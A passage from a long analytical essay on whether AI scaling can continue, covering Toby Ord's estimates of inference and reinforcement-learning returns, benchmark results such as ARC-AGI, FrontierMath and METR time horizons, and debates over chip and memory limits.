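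Suppose a score rises by 30 points each time the computation grows tenfold. If a score of 20% takes 1 unit of computation, 50% takes 10 units and 80% takes 100. Raising the score from 20% to 30% takes a little over 1 extra unit, while raising it from 70% to 80% takes about 54. On a graph with ordinary axes, the line would become almost flat as the computation grew.

A simple procedure called brute force produces a similar line. The software runs the model many times on each problem and keeps any correct answer. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten have a 10% chance of producing at least one right answer and 100 have a 63% chance. Across a set of problems of mixed difficulty, the share solved climbs with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Ord found lines of this kind in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of brute force on several tests of mathematics and programming. He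 guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but he couldn't tell from OpenAI's chart because its horizontal axis had no numbers.

Ord (2025) also examines o3, the model after o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, o3's best result was 88%, against 32% for o1. But o3's high-cost setting used more than 1,000 times as much computation as o1's low-cost setting, and the two models were never tested at the same cost. The high-cost setting was first estimated to cost about $3,000 a task, while an untrained person would do the same task for $3. In April 2025 the testers raised their cost estimate for o3's low-cost setting tenfold, and Ord inferred that the high-cost setting had cost about $30,000 a task. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen a long way since then, so the example is better evidence of how computation rises with performance than of what such puzzles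 cost to solve now.

Reducing the computation needed by a constant factor shifts the curve to the left on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score. Alpha-beta pruning, an old method that lets chess programs skip hopeless lines of play, roughly halves the exponent in the computation needed to search ahead and so doubles the slope. People also have a steeper slope than the models. In a 2024 test by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, human experts gained more from extra time on machine-learning research problems than the models did.

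### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), or reward training, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check. The developer then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Ord published his estimate of how well this scales in October 2025, as *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and followed it with a preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

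He took his main figure from the two o1 charts, which each cover a hundredfold increase in computation. The score rises from about 20% to 80% on the inference chart and from about 33% to 66% on the reward-training chart. He takes the second slope to be half the first, so reward training needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 100 times the inference or 10,000 times the reward training. On a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, close to what his rule predicts.

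Ord compares reward training with pre-training through their equivalents in inference. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pre-training computation of the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. By Ord's estimate, reward training needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so it would have to increase a millionfold for an improvement the size of a GPT generation.

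Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt in reward training. In pre-training it gets a correction for every token, whereas in reward training it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reward training supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does.

At first, developers could greatly increase reward training without adding much to total computation, because they started with so little of it. If it adds 1% to the computation used for pre-training, ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it uses as much computation as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training computation by 5.5. A chart that the company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord calculates that a further millionfold increase would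 mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the original, and using five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025 he expected that after another tenfold increase, developers would no longer be able to scale up reward training with little extra computation. The preprint, a month later, allowed for a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

These numbers are rougher than they look. The millionfold figure treats a rise of 33 points, from 33% to 66%, as half of the 60-point rise on the other chart. Using the exact ratio lowers the figure to about 285,000. Nearly all the data come from one company and one mathematics competition. Ord also cites a chart on which GPT-5 matches o3 with a third of the tokens, as his rule would predict if GPT-5 had ten times the reward training. OpenAI hadn't published that amount, so the chart doesn't test the rule.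 Still, a 285,000-fold increase is also unaffordable, so his main conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by a fairly large factor.

With reward training nearly exhausted, he expects further gains to come mainly from longer reasoning, which makes every query cost more. When Anthropic turned an earlier model into its first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, most of the improvement came from letting the model write about 30 times as many tokens. If a company already spends more on serving its models than on training them, multiplying the cost of serving by 30 adds far more to its spending than raising the cost of training by 1%, and having more customers doesn't help.

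### What researchers have measured since

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the first large public study of the question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that success on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after computation C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the upper limit on R. C_mid is the computation at which R has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16 times as much computation. If B is 0.5, it takes 256 times as much.

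Premise 2 looks optimistic because, with the model and training data fixed, no amount of reward training can raise performance above the ceiling, A. But Khatri and colleagues also found that changing the method can raise A. When they did the arithmetic in the model's final layer with more digits, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. These are the kind of improvements that Ord asks for. Most of the other choices they tested changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

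Their curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, also closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, using a model with 14 billion parameters. They could barely tell the two apart over the range they used for fitting. When they continued training to nearly twice the computation, a version trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

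For language models, these tests extend the curves by a factor of about two or three, far less than Ord's factor of a million. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports reliable extrapolation over a hundredfold range, but for the chess-style skill ratings of agents that apparently aren't language models.

Reward training also doesn't always add abilities. It did on BoxNet, a reasoning task on which the model that Cheng and colleagues used originally solved 3.8% of problems on its first attempt and 34% when it had 1,024 attempts. After reward training on mathematics, it solved 9.9% and 51%. But on many mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the untrained one on the first attempt and worse over 1,024. The researchers' explanation is that the model settles on fewer strategies, which helps when those strategies work and hurts when a problem needs one that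 training has suppressed. In those cases, reward training mostly gives users on the first try answers they could have got by running the untrained model many times.

Pre-training and reward training also affect each other, which Ord's comparison leaves out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this using chess, because experiments on full-size language models would have cost too much. Models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters were trained to predict moves in human games, then rewarded for solving puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reward training added a fixed amount to the score, as on Ord's charts, but models with more pre-training started higher and gained more from each increase. The best share of computation for reward training grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. A language model trained on mathematical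 text behaved the same way. So a developer who increases both together gains more than separate estimates for each would suggest, but still needs exponentially more computation for steady gains.

### From lower loss to more useful models

A small fall in loss can make a large difference to the things people pay for, such as contracts, working programs and answers to questions.

Ord puts the training computation of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an increase of around 70 times per generation. With κ at 0.05 and no other improvements, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss by only 19%. Yet users could tell the models apart, and GPT-4 could do work that GPT-3 could not.

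One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't matter much. In a page of algebra, the model has to write a great many words and symbols that are easy to predict and a few on which the answer depends. Suppose one token in 100 is decisive, and training raises the model's probability of getting it right from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.022. For a model with a loss of 2, this is a cut of about 1%, which takes a quarter more computation if κ is 0.05. (The example is deliberately favourable. In practice, much of the extra computation goes into predicting unimportant words slightly better.)

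Errors also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. This gain of 0.9 percentage points per step lets a user hand over a job that previously needed constant checking.

Shen and colleagues provide some direct evidence that loss and performance are linked. In their chess experiments, a model's pre-training loss predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reward training. However, few office tasks have one right answer that software can check, as chess puzzles do.

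Even when the returns to computation are poor, an expensive answer can be worth buying if only answers above some threshold of quality are useful. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, a reader called Srdjan accepts that costly inference won't suit widespread use, but says it might still be worthwhile if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. Srdjan doesn't know whether such cases are common. They probably are in mathematics or drug design, where one success can be worth millions and a near miss is worth almost nothing. They are probably rarer in work like processing invoices. If a clerk has to check every invoice anyway, halving the errors saves little, and few firms would pay ten times as much for it.

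Value could therefore grow exponentially along with cost. OpenAI has made roughly this claim, with graphs on which its computation and revenue both triple each year. Ben West raised this idea with Ord in a February 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). West noted that if a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, its value can't cover costs that more than double, though he thought this way of valuing the work was probably too simple. Ord suspects that agents' costs are rising faster than the length of their tasks.

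Ord accepted OpenAI's numbers but doubted that more computation had driven its revenue growth. If revenue triples whenever computation triples, the exponent is 1, compared with 0.05 for the effect of computation on loss. He found it hard to believe that a company's sales would follow such a neat rule despite changes in technology, competition and pricing. He thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI buy more computation. A company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips would show the same pattern regardless of how much the chips improved its products.

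### Whether new methods can restart the gains

In the same discussion, Ord gave an overall view that is milder than some of his titles suggest. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pre-training will continue to hold, but he doubts that adding chips will keep producing practical gains at the old rate. He thinks developers will probably keep scaling pre-training, reward training and inference together, perhaps in proportions of 3 to 1 to 2. He expects the "tail-wind" that scaling has given AI since 2020 to weaken by about half, so that scaling remains important but is no longer the main factor in who leads and how fast the field moves. When West asked about timing, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also warned that reward training works best where software can check the answer, so test scores may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

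Srdjan's main objection is that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, when gains from pre-training were slowing. Reward training and long reasoning then arrived, and progress continued. A long upward trend often consists of many S-curves, each starting as the previous one flattens. Ord accepts that this may happen again and compares the pattern to Moore's law.

The objection limits what follows from premise 2. Steady gains from any one method need exponentially more computation, but a developer that switches to a new method starts again from a small base. By Ord's own estimate, developers increased reward training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total computation used for training. Another new method could also bring gains for little added computation at first, but nobody can guarantee that one will be found, and further gains from each method will eventually require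 much more.

Srdjan suggests that developers could also use computation at inference for training, by letting a model reason at great length, keeping its best work, and training the next model on it. The next model might then reach the same answers with less reasoning, so the developer would pay for the extra computation once instead of users paying for it on every query.

### The computation in the law and the resources it takes

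Scaling laws are about numbers of operations. They don't specify how much electricity, money or time each operation takes. Lu calls the computation in the formula "logical compute" and separates it from the physical burden of supplying it:

energy used = logical compute ÷ operations delivered per joule

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 28 gigawatt-hours on machines that deliver 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Machines twice as efficient would reach the same loss with 14 gigawatt-hours. Lu's sources of efficiency include better chips, arithmetic with fewer digits, designs that use only part of the model for each token, and software that keeps the chips busy. These reduce the energy needed to reach a given loss, and none of them has to change κ.

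Ord regards improvements of this kind as minor. He writes that better algorithms have cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3 a year, but that if a method needs exponentially growing computation, dividing the amount by 3 leaves the growth exponential. That is true of a single improvement. If the division happens every year, the computation needed for a given task also falls exponentially, which can cancel the growth. Lu's paper makes this argument formally, though it rests on the existing law and offers no new measurements.

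Lu's formula can show how much difference repeated efficiency gains make. With κ at 0.063, a developer who adds the same physical resources every year for ten years reduces the excess loss by 14% if efficiency never improves. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in the classic version of Moore's law, the excess loss falls by 25%, which is hardly runaway improvement.

To cut the excess loss by 10% every year at that exponent, the developer would need 5.3 times as much computation each year. If spending stayed flat, efficiency would have to double about every five months. If κ were 0.15, computation would only have to double each year.

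Premise 2 therefore holds in the form the cost argument needs. With any one method, steady improvement takes inputs that multiply every year, whether or not the improvement is worth the price. How long the inputs can keep multiplying depends on chips, algorithms, electricity and money, which premise 3 covers.

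## Whether larger models have become generally capable

Poor returns to computation would matter less if language models were already close to being generally capable. Many people who expect a singularity from these models believe they are. They think a model becomes generally capable once it predicts text well enough. Critics answer that predicting text can't make a model generally capable, however much computation developers use.

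### From prediction to problem solving

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the first view in 2023. His example was a detective novel that stops just as the detective is about to name the murderer. He argued that to predict the next word, a model has to work out who did it, which takes some grasp of the characters, their motives and the clues. On this view, every text is the product of something, such as a plot, a proof or a bad mood, and the best way to predict the text is to learn how that thing works.

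Models often can't rely on memorised answers, because there are too many to store. For example, there are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, more than ten for each parameter in a 70-billion-parameter model. A model that can add any such pair must have learned a procedure for addition.

Kenneth Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of learning in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or any indication that there was a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

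A model that predicts text well can still be poor at solving problems, because text contains people's mistakes as well as their successes. Given a hard problem, it may write the wrong answer a weak student would give. Reward training reinforces whatever leads to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using this training on a model that had been given no specially prepared worked examples. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

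Learning to predict text can teach a model general procedures, but it doesn't always. Models saw a great deal of arithmetic in training, yet for years they got long multiplications wrong unless they wrote out the steps. Reward training may also add less than it seems to. Cheng and colleagues found that on many mathematics tests, models without reward training could reach the same answers given enough attempts.

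### What critics and believers predicted

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text holds too little information about the physical world. In a January 2022 podcast he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. That prediction failed quickly, and by 2023 models were answering such questions easily. (LeCun could fairly reply that describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot arm.)

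His other argument is mathematical. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models now write answers of that length and often get them right, because they can correct earlier errors, which the formula assumes is impossible. Alliancy, a French business outlet, reported in September 2026 that LeCun still doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

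The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He argued that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, the kind that ordinary computer programs do. Two months later he listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions. Progress in deep learning did not stall in 2022, but his prediction about the cook still looks very likely to hold.

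François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made an objection that is easier to test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given its initial knowledge and amount of practice. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of generality. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar, so that training a system for them in advance would be difficult.

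Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that models could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He thought such a system could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

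### Scores across many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 167 in September 2026. The frontier rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by nearly 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

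The index gives some support to the case for generality. A single number can summarise so many different tests only if models that do better on one tend to do better on the others, and they do. But the index can't show how large the gains in ability are. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, while no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A small gain on a test may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The index can therefore rank Astra above GPT-5, but by itself it can't establish that progress has sped up.

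### ARC-AGI

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run his tests, released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. At launch, models without reasoning scored 0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 4% at an estimated $200 a task. By the end of the year, the winning entry in ARC Prize's competition, a system built for these puzzles, had scored 24% at $0.20 a task (ARC Prize, 2025). In February 2026, ARC Prize measured Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77% for $0.96 a task.

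The score rose nearly twentyfold while the cost per answer fell by a factor of about 200, so higher spending can't explain the gain. Training on similar puzzles might explain some of it, because developers can generate any number of them.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. The best model scored about 0.5% at launch, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

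Both of Astra's scores are genuine, but they come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each screen and sends its moves to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets too long.

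OpenAI explained why this matters about five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to figure out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

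A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, so the 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do in use, though the 62.7% is better for comparing companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage, like much of the press, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

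Other models may also have been better than their scores. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the size of the jump suggests that a low score on this test was weak evidence that a model couldn't learn.

Better scores usually cost more, but Astra also achieved a better score at a lower cost. In the Standard harness, the test cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at the medium one, which scored only 38.6%. Thinking longer before each move probably helped Astra avoid many wasted moves. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

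With the Provider Adapter and reasoning at its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within a game, it learned at least as efficiently as people do. This is the best evidence so far against Chollet's objection, but it isn't conclusive, because his definition also counts earlier practice. Astra's training gave it far more practice than any person gets, and developers can practise on 25 public games. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that AGI is here, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers.

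### FrontierMath Tier 4

Unlike ARC-AGI, which people find easy, FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that almost nobody can solve. Research mathematicians wrote the problems, each of which can take a specialist weeks and has a definite answer that software can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

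The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a new Tier 4 of 43 problems. The change makes the comparison inexact but explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, solving 5% of the whole set would mean solving about 9% of the rest.

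Targeted effort is harder to rule out. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to many of the original problems and solutions. Reward training also depends on problems with checkable answers, so one would expect it to work best in mathematics.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time human experts need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon. METR's researchers time experts on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes experts two hours, but it fails half of such tasks.

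The original GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. In January, METR (2026) used an enlarged set of tasks to estimate that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The values below come from METR's data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
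| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. This requires many tasks that the model fails, and few of METR's 228 tasks are long enough, so one more success or failure on a long task can move the estimate by hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 already runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

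*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the times humans need for each task, some of which are guesses because nobody completed the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier jump first, so each recent doubling probably represents more progress than an early one.

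Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart. Many who share it imply that models will soon replace a large share of office workers, though the tasks it is based on are mostly software engineering.

### Where the models still fail

Employers usually need a success rate above 50%. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, but the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. If the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 held at higher success rates, the model's 95% horizon would be about 5 minutes. This estimate is very rough because it falls in the range where Fithian found that task length hardly matters. Still, a model that can do half of all jobs that take a day and a half may also fail at many that take half an hour.

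Horizons are also shorter in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. That puts the 50% horizon at around three hours or less, compared with 12 hours on METR's tasks for a model from February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do, and that the gap is widening.

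He is right about the level, but OpenAI's numbers show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. Since they did better on tasks twice as long, the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Models do worst where success is hard to define. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

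Results also vary widely by kind of work. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed unaided at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the software that serves its models. Models are supposed to be best at coding, so the 25% figure suggests that skill on coding tests carries over only partly to large working systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents also struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

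Newer models still aren't generally capable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, though two of them lead Epoch's Capabilities Index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

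Models are also weak at learning on the job, because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Saved notes can make up for this when the model needs to remember facts, but they probably work less well for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down.

Models are further behind in physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is useful, but a robot handling a part every ten seconds would still make a mistake about every four minutes. Sorting parts at one station is also a much narrower task than cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

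### How much of the improvement is general

Higher spending per answer explains only a small part of the improvement. Running o3 on ARC-AGI was expensive, but later scores on the test rose as costs fell. OpenAI also reports that Astra completes 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes per task.

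Astra improved on GPT-5.5 even without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on 37 benchmarks where models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The improvement may have required more computation per token, because Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", which would mean that it runs each token through some of the same layers more than once.

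Targeted effort explains much more of the progress. The largest gains are in mathematics, programming and games, where software can check the result and developers can reward it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that even METR's widely discussed November finding, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, relied on scores from well-specified tests. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reward training took up a large share of developers' computation. Such a slowdown would suggest that a good part of the recent speed came from a one-off increase in reward training.

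But targeting can't explain everything. One model does well at Othello-like games, contracts and number theory, for which developers 20 years ago would have built separate systems, and Astra learned hidden games from scratch. If being generally capable means being competent at most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, the best models qualify when a task is self-contained and has a clear measure of success, but not yet when the work involves deciding what is worth doing or learning a job over months.

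Good's loop needs both kinds of ability, at least if it is to run without people. The remaining gaps in the models' abilities give the cost argument some support, since closing them may take far more computation or a method that nobody has found yet. The claim that language models merely repeat their training text is false, so it does not support the argument.

### Whether a new method is needed

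Some researchers expect more training to close the gaps, while others think that learning on the job will require a different design. The second group argues that predicting text teaches a network to imitate what people wrote after they had learned something, not how to learn. Rewarding the network for solving problems improves the skills it has at the end of training, but the network still stops learning when the developer freezes the weights.

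A common reply is that the large laboratories would find the missing method. They have thousands of researchers and enormous computing power, but little reason to risk much of either on alternatives while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, they could all start looking for another method at once. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is some precedent. Some well-funded people are already looking. LeCun, for example, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that trains models to predict how the physical world behaves.

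This reply is good evidence that people will look hard for a way to make networks keep learning, but weaker evidence that they will find one soon. Reasoning models combined two techniques that researchers already understood, text prediction and reinforcement learning. Getting a network to learn for years without forgetting what it knew is an older problem that decades of work haven't solved at this scale, and nobody can reliably predict when it will be solved.

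A new method could also change the cost argument. The brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible. If a laboratory found a way to do it on chips, today's scaling laws would be a poor guide to the cost of further progress. The resulting system might not be a large language model, so a singularity could happen even if LLMs never produced one.

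## Whether better chips, better algorithms and more electricity can cover the cost

With any one method, the computation needed for steady improvement multiplies every year. Premise 3 is that better chips, better algorithms and more electricity won't keep up. Dettmers argues for this premise mainly from how chips work.

### Why Dettmers thinks chips have stopped improving

Dettmers holds that the resources needed to move numbers between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with movement, so memory takes a larger share with each generation. For example, a processor's caches, which hold numbers it will soon need, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they sit farther from the arithmetic units. He says memory now fills almost the whole area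 of a chip. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, about 10,000 times as many as an H100, but the memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough.

In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist Hennessy gives 2016 figures for the energy used by arithmetic and by reading memory. Reading from the nearest cache takes about 9 times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and reading from a separate memory chip takes 1,200 to 2,400 times as much as the multiplication.

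Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, which take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so fetching every weight once takes 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 milliseconds. The model is too big for one H100, but splitting it across several shortens both times equally. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. If the provider serves 300 users at once, it can use each fetched weight 300 times, and the two times are about equal. But each user's stored results from earlier text are different and can't be shared between users, so memory still limits long agent sessions.

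Dettmers says that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that the gains since then came from features a designer can add only once. Chips switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. They gained Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and then high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. After that, designers cut the numbers to 8 bits and then to 4. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles how many a chip can move and process, but a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. His own research on quantization convinced him that any further change would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

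He still sees gains in how companies connect the chips in a rack, but expects these to run out in 2026 or 2027. Steady progress through scaling requires exponentially more computation. In the past, chips improved fast enough that developers' costs rose by roughly the same amount for each step of progress. Without better chips, their costs grow exponentially too, so in December 2025 he gave scaling only "maybe one, maybe two more years".

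### Fu's reply

Dan Fu argued in a reply a week later that developers leave much of their chips' performance unused. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. He expects further gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He also points out that the models then in use had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what models trained on the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips each, could do.

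Fu leads the Together AI team that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. The company sells computing power and software for running models, so it benefits if customers believe that better software can get far more out of a chip. His figures are still plausible, because Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used for a ChatGPT answer also assumed that a chip serving a model reaches about a tenth of its peak computing speed.

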